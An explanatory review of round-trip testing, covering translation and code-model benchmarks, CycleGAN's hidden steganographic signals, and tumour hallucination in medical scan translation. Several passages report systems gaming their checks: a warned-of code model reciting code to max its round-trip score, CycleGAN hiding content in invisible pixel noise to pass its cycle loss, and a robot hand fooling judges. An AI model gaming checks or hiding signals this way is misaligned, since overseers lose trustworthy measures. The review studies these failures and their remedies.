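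Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared round-trip scores with user ratings on LMArena, a site where people rate models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.94, against −0.09 for a popular benchmark of translated mathematics problems. The 0.94 comes from only six entries (three models, each with and without a reasoning mode), and with six entries it means the two rankings differ by one swap between neighbours. LMArena users rate many kinds of answers, so their ratings do not measure translation directly.

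Their main benchmark is harder because each text passes through four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, before it returns to English. A language model compares the returned text with the original and deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The pass mark is 80. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, passed on 97% of texts in the three chains of widely used languages. In the two chains that included languages such as Amharic and Quechua, it passed on 59%, and the next best model passed on 32%. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* chains edits to documents in a similar way.

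Small losses add up over a chain of steps, which makes them easier to detect. If each of the five steps were equally likely to ruin a text and no later step repaired it, a 59% pass rate would mean that each step succeeded about 90% of the time. But the steps aren't equally hard, and the final score doesn't show which ones caused the failures.

A round trip can lose information without either translation being wrong. *SemMT* (2020), which describes a method for testing translation software, notes that nouns in Chinese and Japanese have the same form in the singular and plural. "Dogs" can therefore be translated correctly into Chinese and come back as "dog".

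### Changing one word

*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) describes a way to test a translator without translating back. It relies on the observation that two sentences differing in one word usually have translations with the same grammatical structure. Google Translate gave correct Chinese for "I live on campus with smart people" and for the same sentence with "cute" in place of "smart", but with "tall", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall".

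The method has four steps:

1. A language model, BERT, replaces one noun or adjective with another that fits the context. Repeating this for other words produces a list of variants.
2. The translator under test translates the original and all the variants.
3. A parser labels the grammatical relations in each translation, such as subject, object and modifier.
4. The program counts the relations of each type and adds up the differences between the original's translation and each variant's. If the total exceeds a threshold, it reports the pair.

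He and colleagues applied this method to 200 sentences from CNN articles on politics and business, translated from English into Chinese. They read every report and counted it as right if the translation of the original sentence or of its most deviant variant contained an error. By this measure, 64 reports (69.5%) were right for Google Translate and 70 (70%) for Bing Microsoft Translator. A stricter threshold raised the share for Bing to 86% but produced fewer reports.

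Someone reading only the Chinese would probably miss many of the errors. Bing reduced "lying to Congress", which is a crime, to "lying". It also translated "the South", meaning the southern United States, as South Korea. Google correctly translated a sentence saying that certain institutions "remain bastions of privilege", but when BERT replaced "bastions" with "prisoners", Google's translation meant "prisoners' privilege".

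False alarms had three main causes. BERT sometimes produced nonsense, such as "on the fact" in place of "on the way". The parser made mistakes. Some phrases also have several good translations that differ in structure, as "10 years from now" and "after 10 years" do in English.

In evaluating structure-invariant testing, He and colleagues inspected only what the program reported, so the number of errors it missed is unknown. Their opening example shows how it could miss one. Zurich Zoo's website said in German that children up to 15 get in free on their birthday, and Google's English version left out the birthday. If Google also left it out whichever noun the tester changed, the test would pass. A round trip would probably expose the omission, because nothing in the English would lead the backward translator to add a birthday. Structure-invariant testing, however, uses only forward translations,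 so a failure cannot come from the backward translation.

*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) lists several later methods that use other relations, including TransRepair, which also tries to repair the errors it finds.

### Describing code and writing it again

Code has an advantage over prose in round-trip tests because a tester can run it. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) ask a model to describe a few lines of a program in at most 128 characters. They then replace the lines with the description and ask the same model to write the missing code. The round trip succeeds if the program then passes its tests.

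A model can describe the same code in several ways, so they take the average over a number of attempts:

RTC(*x*) ≈ (1 / *N*_f *N*_b) Σ_y Σ_x̂ sim(*x̂*, *x*).

Here *x* is the original code, *y* runs over *N*_f descriptions, and *x̂* runs over the *N*_b new versions written from each description. The similarity function sim is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. With three descriptions and one new version from each, a score of ⅓ means that one of the three new versions passed all the tests.

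Allamanis and colleagues compared this score with the usual one on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises with human-written instructions. The last column gives the round-trip score they got after replacing the description with "TODO: Implement."

| Model | Usual score (%) | Round trip (%) | Without a description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
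| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 |

The correlation between the usual score and the round-trip score was 0.96, and it was also 0.96 on ARCADE, a set of data-analysis tasks. The rank correlations were 0.90 and 0.81. Model size cannot fully explain these correlations, because the three PaLM 2 models are the same size and the round-trip score still ranks them correctly.

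Round-trip scores are much more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often a model is right. DeepSeek-Coder, for example, solved 76% of the exercises from human instructions but only 40% from its own descriptions, partly because the human instructions include sample inputs and outputs.

The last column gives scores without a description, a control that other round-trip checks could use. Gemini Nano 2 scored 15.2% this way, about four fifths of its full score. A function named "is_palindrome", for example, needs little explanation. Allamanis and colleagues call the difference between the scores with and without a description the forward lift, which measures how much the description contributed. For PaLM 2-S the lift was slightly negative, so its descriptions did not help.

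They also tried the method on 58 open-source projects, after discarding any stretch of code whose deletion changed no test result. This removed about 40% of the samples. A model could have passed the tests on those samples by writing nothing, or any harmless code. Running the tests is a much stronger comparison than counting shared words, but it checks only the behavior the tests cover.

In the round-trip test for edits, a model sees the old and new versions of some code, describes the change, and then applies that description to the old version. On 1,000 changes from code reviews, Gemini Pro reproduced the new version exactly in 12.9% of attempts and Gemini Nano 2 in 5.2%. Their BLEU scores were much closer, at 73.7 and 72.3, because an edit leaves most of the code unchanged, so an editor that does nothing also scores well.

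The known answers in this set were sometimes a worse check than the round trip. In one case, a programmer replaced "localhost" with "127.0.0.1", but the reference description was a reviewer's comment about checking whether another program had finished. Gemini Pro described the replacement correctly three times and recovered the edit each time, but all three descriptions looked like failures when compared with the comment.

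### Requiring every symbol back

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) tests round trips without a similarity function. Its benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, uses lossless compression, where decoding must restore the original exactly. A model receives a text and the code of a compression program and must write the compressed result without running any code. In other tasks it recovers the text from the compressed result, or works out one direction from the code for the other. Because the original text and the correct compressed result are both known, the benchmark scores each direction separately.

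Maveli and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, with up to 33 billion parameters, using 250 inputs and four algorithms. The simplest algorithm, run-length encoding, turns "aaab" into "three a, one b". The results below are for the strongest model, QwQ-32B, and show the percentage of inputs for which at least one of five attempts was right.

| Algorithm | How it works | Encoding | Decoding |
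|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | Replaces repeats with counts | 57.6 | 53.2 |
| LZW | Builds a dictionary of strings already seen | 18.0 | 12.6 |
| Arithmetic | Turns the whole text into a number between 0 and 1 | 27.6 | 2.3 |
| Huffman | Gives frequent characters shorter codes | 0.0 | 7.9 |

None of the 15 models produced a correct Huffman encoding from the encoder's code. With arithmetic coding, QwQ-32B succeeded about twelve times as often at encoding as at decoding. It would probably decode most of its correct encodings incorrectly, so a tester who saw only the original input and the final output would mistake them for encoding errors.

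A similarity score can also accept outputs that exact matching would reject. The run-length encodings by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were on average 84% similar to the correct ones, character by character, but only 20% were exactly right. An encoding of average similarity would pass the 0.8 threshold used for the price list.

Training QwQ-32B on worked examples raised its success at LZW encoding to 87.5% and at arithmetic encoding to 78.6%, but arithmetic decoding reached only 30.8% and Huffman encoding stayed at zero. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answers helped mainly in the first round. Maveli and colleagues conclude that current models lack the internal coherence these round trips need. Their evidence supports this for fairly small models working without tools. Much stronger models now exist, and any model that can run code could run the compression program itself.

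### Good endings from bad middle steps

In these studies, round-trip scores agree with known answers when testers average over many items and compare systems with similar weaknesses. Chance errors largely cancel in an average, but a consistent, reversible error, such as leaving unknown words in English, raises the score every time. The office chair in the price list passed for the same reason.

Zhuo and colleagues measured the effect of such copying by using round-trip scores to rank two copying systems alongside three to five ordinary ones. The correlation between predicted and actual quality fell to between −0.30 and −0.40. They then had all the competing systems translate each system's output back, and averaged the results. This identified the copying systems in every trial and raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.98. Someone testing editors could likewise use a different editor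 for the backward edit, although this won't help if both editors make the same mistake.

Good translators can also recover the original text from a bad intermediate translation. Skorobogat and colleagues ran a separate test with idioms, ambiguous words and other expressions that round trips traditionally handle badly. They found that stronger models often preserved an awkward or overly literal phrase when translating back instead of correcting it, and took this as a sign that current models don't hide their errors. That argument works when the phrase is still awkward in English, but not when an idiom has been translated word for word, because a literal translation back restores the idiom, as happened with "tit for tat". The models' ranking on these items closely matched their ranking on the main benchmark, but both rankings come from round trips, so neither is a check on the intermediate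 translation itself.

Allamanis and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect round-trip score by reciting the code when asked to describe it, then copying it back. They limit descriptions to 128 characters, which leaves little room for this, and they think it unlikely in models trained in the usual way. However, they warn that it could arise naturally in a model trained to maximise the round-trip score itself.

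## CycleGAN: a perfect round trip through hidden information

What Allamanis and colleagues warned about had already happened with images seven years earlier. CycleGAN, a method for turning one kind of image into another, used the round-trip error as part of its training objective, and its round trips came out almost perfect. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) found that this was because much of the content was carried in a signal too faint to see. Steganography means concealing a message inside something that looks innocent. Vision researchers had already used round trips for years, but to check finished results, and they worked well for that purpose.

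### Tracking forwards and backwards

A tracker follows a point, such as the corner of a car window, from one video frame to the next. When it loses the point, it usually carries on with a different one. To detect this, Kalal, Mikolajczyk and Matas (2010), in *Forward-Backward Error*, run the tracker forward for *k* frames from a starting point *x*_t, then run it backward from wherever it ended up. If it arrives at *x̂*_t in the first frame, the forward-backward error is the distance between the two points:

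FB = ‖*x*_t − *x̂*_t‖.

The method relies on failures being somewhat random. A tracker that has lost its point drifts in one direction, and it will probably drift in a different one on the way back.

Kalal and colleagues tested this on 100 photographs that they had distorted by known amounts, so they knew where each point should end up. A standard tracker placed 65% of the points within two pixels of the right position. When they accepted only points with a forward-backward error below one pixel, 96% of the accepted points were right, and the check accepted 95% of all the right ones. These figures imply that the check rejected about 93% of the bad tracks, a far higher rate than in the language-model tests by Cho and colleagues.

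The forward-backward check worked even better when combined with a check on appearance. On a 140-frame video of a pedestrian, a tracker that discarded points with a high forward-backward error followed its target for 37 frames, and one that discarded points whose surroundings had changed in appearance followed it for 40. A tracker that used both checks followed it for all 140.

Kalal and colleagues also described a case in which their check is useless. Another group's tracker used the reversibility of time in its predictions. Its forward and backward paths agree by definition, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

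### From a check to a training signal

The same idea extends to longer loops. Software that reconstructs a building from photographs estimates how the camera moved between each pair of pictures. The movements from A to B, B to C and C back to A should cancel out. If they don't, at least one estimate is wrong, often because the building has rows of identical windows and the software matched the wrong ones. A single loop doesn't show which estimate is wrong, so *Disambiguating Visual Relations Using Loop Constraints* (Zach, Klopschitz and Pollefeys, 2010) combines evidence from many loops to infer which ones probably are.

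*Learning Dense Correspondence via 3D-guided Cycle Consistency* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and colleagues, 2016) went further and trained a network on the loop. The network had to match each pixel in a photograph of one car to a pixel in a photograph of a different car. Nobody had labelled such matches, so Zhou and colleagues rendered a 3D model of a similar car from both viewpoints, which gave them two images whose correct matches they knew. The network predicted matches from the first rendering to the first photograph, then to the second photograph, and then to the second rendering. Training reduced the difference between the matches produced by this chain and the known matches between the renderings. Without those known matches, the network could have made the loop consistent by predicting that no pixel moves.

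Even so, the network learned a shortcut. It also predicted whether each pixel had a match, and the predictions along the chain were multiplied together. Background pixels in a rendering have no match, so the correct product was zero. The network could easily predict zero at the first step because the background was blank. The product was then zero whatever the network predicted between the two photographs, the only step that mattered. Zhou and colleagues had to fix the predictions for the outer steps at one and train only the middle one.

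### The two losses in CycleGAN

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN for translating between two collections of images that have no matching pairs, such as landscape photographs and Monet's paintings, or horses and zebras. Without pairs, there is no known answer to compare a translated image with. In the example discussed here, X is a collection of aerial photographs and Y is a collection of maps.

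The system has two generators, which are networks that output images. G turns a photograph into a map, and F turns a map into a photograph. It also has two discriminators, D_Y and D_X, which estimate the probability that a map or a photograph is real rather than generated. The adversarial loss for G is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = 𝔼_y[log D_Y(*y*)] + 𝔼_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(*x*)))],

where 𝔼 stands for the average over a collection. Training adjusts D_Y to make this quantity large and G to make it small, and F and D_X have a matching loss. (In practice Zhu and colleagues used a squared-error version, which trains more stably.) This term is meant to prevent maps that don't look like maps, but it doesn't tie a map to its photograph. G could give every photograph a realistic map of some other neighbourhood, and D_Y would have no way of telling. G could also collapse and produce the same map every time.

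The cycle-consistency loss is meant to rule that out:

L_cyc(G, F) = 𝔼_x‖F(G(*x*)) − *x*‖₁ + 𝔼_y‖G(F(*y*)) − *y*‖₁.

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. If G drew the wrong neighbourhood, the reasoning goes, F could not get back to the right photograph. The full objective adds everything up, with λ = 10:

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ L_cyc(G, F).

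L_cyc is thus a round-trip check in both directions, with pixel difference as the similarity function.

Zhu and colleagues removed each loss term in turn to see whether it was needed. When turning street photographs into maps of labelled regions (road, car, building), the full version labelled 58% of pixels correctly, compared with 10% using the cycle-consistency loss alone and 53% using the adversarial losses alone. In the examples they show, however, the adversarial-only version had collapsed and produced the same map for every photograph. Street scenes are presumably similar enough for one fixed map to get about half the pixels right.

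They also found changes that neither term prevented. When turning paintings into photographs, the generator often made a daytime scene into a sunset, since the other generator could change it back. For this task they added a third term, in effect a no-op test, under which a generator given an image already in the target style should return it unchanged. In the labelling task, the system sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. This kind of consistent swap is far more serious in medical scans.

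Zhu and colleagues reported it as a strength that the returned images were often close to the originals, even when one collection held much more varied information than the other, as with photographs and maps.

### Dots on a white roof

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then tested it on photographs outside the training set. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as plain grey, but when F turned the map back into a photograph, the dots were in their original places. They found similar results with nearly every photograph they tried and with other collections of images. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse case, in which a map is converted to a satellite picture with no visible lettering and back, and the town names reappear correctly.

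A faithful map could not have let F recover the dots, because the same map fits a huge number of photographs that differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. F would have had to invent a roof. The dots must have been encoded somewhere in the map's pixel values. When Chu and colleagues zoomed in on areas that looked plain, they found small variations from pixel to pixel, and a filter that stretches the contrast within each small neighbourhood brought out a fine texture there. They applied the same filter to a genuine map for comparison, and the generated map had a signal that the genuine one lacked.

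Very little variation would be enough. In a simplified code, G could paint the roof at grey level 200 out of 256 where it is white, and at 201 where there is a black dot. No viewer could see the difference, but F could learn to turn 200 into white and 201 into black. A 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 values. If each can shift by one level, the map can carry about 25 kilobytes of extra information, roughly enough for a JPEG of the original photograph.

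To find out what the real signal was like, Chu and colleagues added random noise *z* to the map and measured how much the returned photograph changed:

V = 𝔼‖F(G(*x*) + *z*) − F(G(*x*))‖₁.

Averaged over 50 photographs, V nearly reached its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three brightness levels. Noise this faint is still invisible. Saving the map as an ordinary JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. F therefore got most of its information from faint, fine-grained variation rather than the broader shapes that a person would recognise as the map.

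They also tried editing the signal. They pasted a tree onto a grass field in one photograph, and in a second copy they pasted it somewhere else. Each altered photograph gave a slightly different map from the original:

Δ′ = G(*x*′) − G(*x*) and Δ″ = G(*x*″) − G(*x*).

When they added both differences to the original map, F returned a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts. For changes this small, F behaved almost linearly, so separate additions to the map produced separate additions to the photograph. But each difference spread far beyond the position of the tree, although the part close to the tree was enough to restore it. When they added the same difference to a different map, they did not always get a tree, and sometimes got artefacts.

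### A chosen photograph from almost any map

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a neural network gives a badly wrong output. To make one, the attacker calculates how the output would change if each pixel changed, shifts the pixels a little in the useful direction, and repeats. Chu and colleagues did this to F. They picked a target photograph *x** and an unrelated map *y*₀, and starting from *y*₀ they searched for

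*y** = arg min_y ‖F(*y*) − *x**‖,

which is the map whose returned photograph comes closest to the target. The result looked identical to *y*₀, yet F turned it into the chosen photograph. This worked from virtually any starting map.

The attacker minimises a quantity of the same form as the cycle-consistency loss, ‖F(G(*x*)) − *x*‖. The attacker searches for one map that makes F produce one photograph, while training adjusts G until it outputs such a map for every photograph. Chu and colleagues therefore describe CycleGAN's training as a continual adversarial attack on F. Ordinarily the network under attack is fixed or is being trained to resist, but F was also trained to reduce the same loss, which made it easier to attack. The change needed to produce a chosen photograph shrank as training went on.

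*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, classifies this one as collusion between parts that were trained together. It compares the case with a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the people judging it thought it had grasped the object. "Collusion" is a figure of speech, as is the "cheating" that several of these papers mention. Gradient descent lowered a sum of errors, and a faint signal in the map was an easy way to lower it. The comparison is still useful because in both cases the training signal measured a substitute for what the designers wanted.

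### Recoverable, but not visible

In CycleGAN, the substitute is recoverability. The cycle-consistency loss is low whenever F can reconstruct the source from the map's pixel values, but a person using the map needs to see the relevant content. The two requirements coincide only if F relies on features that a viewer can see, and nothing in the objective makes it do so.

The discriminator doesn't close this gap, because it checks whether a map resembles a real one without comparing it to the matching photograph. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) points out that an image of cells looks just as realistic with a few cells missing. The faint signal might in principle reveal that a map was generated, but the discriminators in these experiments were evidently not sensitive enough to stop it.

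Hiding the roof dots is harmless, since a map is supposed to leave them out, but the hidden signal also covers up real errors. A tester who compares only the first and last pictures can therefore pass a bad edit. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) shows a street scene from a video game in which CycleGAN labelled a car partly as building and partly as tree, yet the return trip restored the car perfectly. Utz and colleagues used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into synthetic microscope images. In their worst example, the drawing contained many nuclei and the synthetic image showed only one, but the return trip recovered the drawing almost pixel for pixel.

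A perfect return is therefore suspicious when an edit must discard information. Turning a colour photograph grey is another such edit, because a faithful editor could only guess the colours on the way back. Even when an edit needs to lose hardly anything, a perfect return isn't proof that the edit is faithful. Bashkirova and colleagues also found signs of the hidden signal when CycleGAN replaced one animated actor with another in the same pose.

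### Noise, denoisers and filters

Most of the remedies wipe out faint signals passing between the two generators during training. For example, if F receives G(*x*) + *z*, where *z* is random noise, a code made of tiny variations no longer lowers the loss, and G has to encode the information more robustly. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, used a denoising network instead. They turned daytime images into night-time ones to train software that labels street scenes, and reported better results than with standard CycleGAN and two other methods.

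Bashkirova and colleagues tried adding noise and using a "guess" discriminator, which receives the original and returned images in random order and has to pick out the generated one. To measure how much F depended on hidden information, they replaced every colour in the intermediate picture with the nearest colour from the official palette. Real label maps use only those colours, so this step should not remove any legitimate information. The table shows how much this step increased the return error, along with each system's sensitivity to noise and the accuracy of its visible output. Lower is better for the first two measures.

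| Images | Measure | CycleGAN | With noise | With guess discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game to labels | Extra error after palette step | 27.4 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| | Sensitivity to noise | 447 | 94 | 213 |
| | Accuracy of labels (%) | 22.6 | 24.0 | 23.7 |
| Photographs to maps | Extra error after palette step | 21.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| | Sensitivity to noise | 251 | 222 | 235 |
| | Accuracy of maps (%) | 23.3 | 24.2 | 24.1 |

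The hidden signal shrank considerably, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. A system trained on matched pairs reached 40.4% on the video game and 30.1% on the maps. The translators with less hidden information were still poor, so most of CycleGAN's errors had other causes. The video-game comparison is also slightly confounded, because the two modified versions gave the cycle-consistency loss less weight than the original did. On the maps, the version with noise used the same weights as the original, and its hidden signal fell by less than half.

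Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, report a larger gain. Their system learned to label street photographs from matched examples, with the return trip to a photograph added to improve the labelling. Before the return trip, they disturbed the labels, either by adding random noise or by rounding the values to a few levels. They scored the labelling by dividing the overlap between predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averaging over the types of object. The score rose by 5.7 percentage points over the same system without noise, and by 4.9 over a network with no return trip, so adding the return trip without noise had made the labelling slightly worse.

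Utz and colleagues compared three remedies on the same task: random noise, a denoiser like the one Porav and colleagues used, and a low-pass filter, which splits the image into coarse and fine patterns and deletes the finest half. For each version of CycleGAN, they generated microscope images with matching drawings, trained a nucleus detector on them, and tested it on real images. Precision is the share of detected nuclei that were real, recall is the share of real nuclei that the detector found, and F1 combines the two. All three are given as percentages.

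| Between the generators | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, stricter matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.3 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Random noise | 87.0 | 39.8 | 50.3 | 44.5 |
| Denoiser | 92.3 | 62.8 | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Low-pass filter | 94.0 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 67.4 |

The noise results varied greatly between the three training runs, probably because noise made training unstable. The denoiser did well but didn't remove all of the hidden signal, since the returned drawing still contained some nuclei that were not in the microscope image. The differences were smaller on a second, more uniform set of images, which had less hidden information to begin with.

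With the low-pass filter, the generated images still did not match the original drawings. But the returned drawings now showed the nuclei that were actually in the generated images, so Utz and colleagues trained the detector on the returned drawings. A round-trip test would now have exposed the mismatch, because the returned drawings differed from the originals.

Wu and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave the extra information a separate path. Chu and colleagues had similarly suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue. In StegoGAN, a small network picks out features with no counterpart in the other collection and passes them directly to the return generator, while noise disrupts any hidden copy in the picture. This also makes the generators less likely to invent such features. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained several systems on photographs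 without motorways and maps that often had them, then tested them on scenes without any. StegoGAN drew no false motorways, while the other methods drew more as the share of training maps with motorways grew. In brain scans, StegoGAN's rate of invented tumours was 4.2%, against 22.7% for CycleGAN.

In the measurements, some hidden information survived both the noise and the denoiser. This casts doubt on the common view, mentioned by Wu and colleagues, that the hidden signal is a quirk that noise or blur can easily fix. A generator trained with weak noise can presumably learn a code just strong enough to survive it.

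### Degrading the picture before the return trip

A tester who cannot retrain an editor can still adapt the remedy. After the forward edit, the tester copies the result and slightly degrades the copy with JPEG compression, blur or faint noise. The tester then runs the backward edit on both the untouched result and the degraded copy, and compares the two returned pictures with the original.

| Return from the untouched result | Return from the degraded copy | Likely explanation |
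|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | Close to the original | The return does not depend on a faint signal |
| Close to the original | Far from it | A hidden signal, or a false alarm |
| Far from the original | Far from it | A fault in either edit, or an edit that has to lose information |

One main cause of false alarms in this test is that degrading the copy can destroy detail that belongs there. The filter that Utz and colleagues used also removes small bright spots inside the nuclei. They argue that this doesn't matter for recovering outlines, but it would matter to anyone checking whether an edit had preserved the spots. Similarly, blur may make small print in a photograph unreadable, and the backward edit would then have to guess what it said.

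Some editors are sensitive to noise even when they have no need to hide information. Bashkirova and colleagues tested another translation system, UNIT, from labels to street scenes and back. A street scene can show everything in the labels, yet faint noise still badly disrupted the return trip. A tester can partly allow for this sensitivity by adding the same noise to a genuine picture of the intermediate kind, such as a real map, and seeing how much the backward edit changes. Increasing the noise gradually also helps. Bashkirova and colleagues found that CycleGAN's return error grew in proportion to the noise when there was no hidden signal, but rose sharply and then levelled off at a noise level of about ten brightness steps out of 256 when there was one.

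For a text file, the equivalent precaution would be to strip comments, metadata and invisible characters before the backward edit. Otherwise, an editor that kept the old euro prices in a hidden comment could restore the price list perfectly, even if it had got the visible dollar figures wrong.

Degrading the copy does not help detect errors that are visible in the intermediate result and are reversed on the way back, such as the exchanged labels for trees and buildings. Using a different system for the backward edit, the remedy for copying translators, should also help against hidden signals, because two editors trained separately have had no chance to learn a shared code. Bashkirova and colleagues did this when they measured translation quality, using an independent network for what they call an "honest" reconstruction. They could train that network only because they had matched pairs of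 images, which most testers lack. A separate backward editor matters most when the forward editor was trained on round trips, as some current image editors were.

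## Medical scans: tumours added, removed or swapped

In medical scans, the labels that CycleGAN exchanges and then exchanges back may be "healthy" and "tumour" instead of trees and buildings.

Researchers have used CycleGAN and similar systems to turn one kind of scan into another, such as MRI into CT. The patient might then need only one scan, and a doctor would read the generated image as if it had come from a scanner.

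### Thirty-three translators

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, studied the effect of training on collections with different proportions of tumour images. They translated brain scans from FLAIR to T1, two MRI settings that show the same tissue with different contrast. Their synthetic data set had both versions of every scan, so they knew what each translation should look like. It contained 1,700 slices, half with tumours, and they kept 300 for testing.

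They compared three kinds of translator and trained each one 11 times, with tumours in anything from 0% to 100% of the target images.

| Translator | Training images | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Unpaired; half of the source images always had tumours | Resembling the target collection, and a good return |
| CondGAN | Paired; source and target had the same share | Resembling a real source-target pair |
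| L1 | Paired; source and target had the same share | Matching the true image pixel by pixel |

In place of a doctor, a small neural network then classified each translated test scan as healthy or tumorous. If the translators had been faithful, the share of scans it classified as tumorous would have been the same for all 11 versions. With CycleGAN, that share rose with the proportion of tumour images in the target collection. The version trained with only healthy target images removed tumours from patients' scans, and the one trained with only tumour images added tumours, some of them hard to spot, to scans of healthy brains.

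The classifier labelled only 80% of the test scans correctly, and it could not detect smaller changes. In some examples it classified all 33 translations correctly, although the tumour visibly grew as the training share rose. Cohen and colleagues therefore also measured the pixel error against the true T1 scan. CondGAN's classifications were steadier than CycleGAN's, but its pixel error still varied with the training share. L1 had the least bias. It failed on tumours when its training data contained none, but it could translate healthy brains after training only on slices with tumours, probably because those slices also contain a lot of healthy tissue.

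The comparison puts CycleGAN at some disadvantage. Half of its source images showed tumours throughout, while the share in its target images changed. The paired translators always had matching shares, so the mismatch may account for some of CycleGAN's larger bias. But unpaired collections can easily differ in this way, because they need not contain the same mix of patients. Cohen and colleagues advised against using such images for diagnosis but did not object to using them as extra training data for other software.

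### A swap that cancels itself out

Zhu and colleagues added the cycle-consistency loss to rule out wrong matchings between source and target images. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that the loss still allows many of them.

As before, G translates source images into target images and F translates them back. Let π be a relabelling, a reversible rule that turns each target image into a target image. It must also preserve the distribution, so that if someone applies π to the whole target collection, every kind of image is as common as before. Now define a second pair of translators:

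G′(*x*) = π(G(*x*)) and F′(*y*) = F(π⁻¹(*y*)).

G′ translates and then relabels, while F′ undoes the relabelling before translating back. The round trip from a source image *x* gives

F′(G′(*x*)) = F(π⁻¹(π(G(*x*)))) = F(G(*x*)).

The returned image is exactly the same as with the original pair, even if that pair was imperfect. The round trip from a target image *y* gives

G′(F′(*y*)) = π(G(F(π⁻¹(*y*)))).

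If the original pair has zero cycle loss, applying F and then G returns the input, which here is π⁻¹(*y*). The right-hand side is then π(π⁻¹(*y*)) = *y*, so the new pair also has zero cycle loss.

The new pair also passes the distribution test, and even a perfect discriminator could not distinguish it from the original pair. If the outputs of G have the same distribution as the target collection, so do the outputs of G′, because π preserves that distribution. In the other direction, π⁻¹ also preserves the target distribution, so F′ produces the same distribution of source images as F.

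Moriakov and colleagues apply the relabelling to the source images instead, which is equivalent for pairs with zero loss. They also prove the converse, that exactly one relabelling connects any two such pairs. CycleGAN's objective therefore has as many perfect solutions as there are relabellings. For two matching collections of ten equally common scans, there are 3,628,800 solutions, only one of which is right. Real images also vary continuously, for example in the size of objects, which makes the number of solutions infinite.

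### Half healthy, half diseased

Suppose both collections contain two brains, A and B, each shown once with a tumour and once without. The relabelling π adds the tumour where it is missing and removes it where it is present.

| Source scan | Correct translation, G | Swapped translation, G′ | Returned by F′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, healthy | A, healthy | A, tumour | A, healthy |
| A, tumour | A, tumour | A, healthy | A, tumour |
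| B, healthy | B, healthy | B, tumour | B, healthy |
| B, tumour | B, tumour | B, healthy | B, tumour |

All four diagnoses in the third column are wrong, but the distribution test passes because the column contains the same four images as the second. Every scan also returns correctly after the round trip. Mirroring the scans would not expose the error either if the system swaps tumours the same way on both sides of the brain.

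The complete swap depends on healthy and tumorous scans being equally common. If both collections have six healthy scans and four with tumours, swapping every label gives four healthy scans and six with tumours, and a good discriminator could detect the difference. The system could still make a partial swap, exchanging the four tumorous scans with four of the healthy ones and leaving the other two alone. The totals would be right, but eight of the ten diagnoses would be wrong. A network would need a rule for choosing which healthy scans to leave alone, which presumably makes such a swap harder to learn.

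In the CycleGAN experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the share of scans with tumours usually differed between the two collections, which makes the problem worse. If a fraction *s* of the source scans and a fraction *t* of the target scans have tumours, a translator that matches the target distribution exactly must change the diagnosis for at least a fraction |*s* − *t*| of the scans. If half the source scans and none of the target scans have tumours, it must remove every tumour. A faithful translator would keep them and so fail to match the target distribution. The training objective therefore favours the wrong translation, whereas with equal shares it favoured neither the right one nor the wrong one. The round trip can still succeed if the healthy-looking scans that used to have a tumour carry even a faint hidden signal that F can detect.

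The proof shows only that swaps are possible. To test whether training produces them, Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, using the same collection on both sides. Leaving each digit unchanged is the obvious solution, but the system learned to swap some of them, such as 2s and 6s. The researchers suspect that the network's design, more than the loss, prevents this from happening more often.

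### Paired examples

Pairing a scan with its true translation rules out any relabelling that would change that translation. In the four-scan example, one pair excludes the complete swap. But a relabelling that affects only other images remains possible, so pairs of healthy scans would not stop a system from, say, exchanging two kinds of tumour. This fits the results for L1, which had the least bias overall but failed when none of its training pairs contained a tumour.

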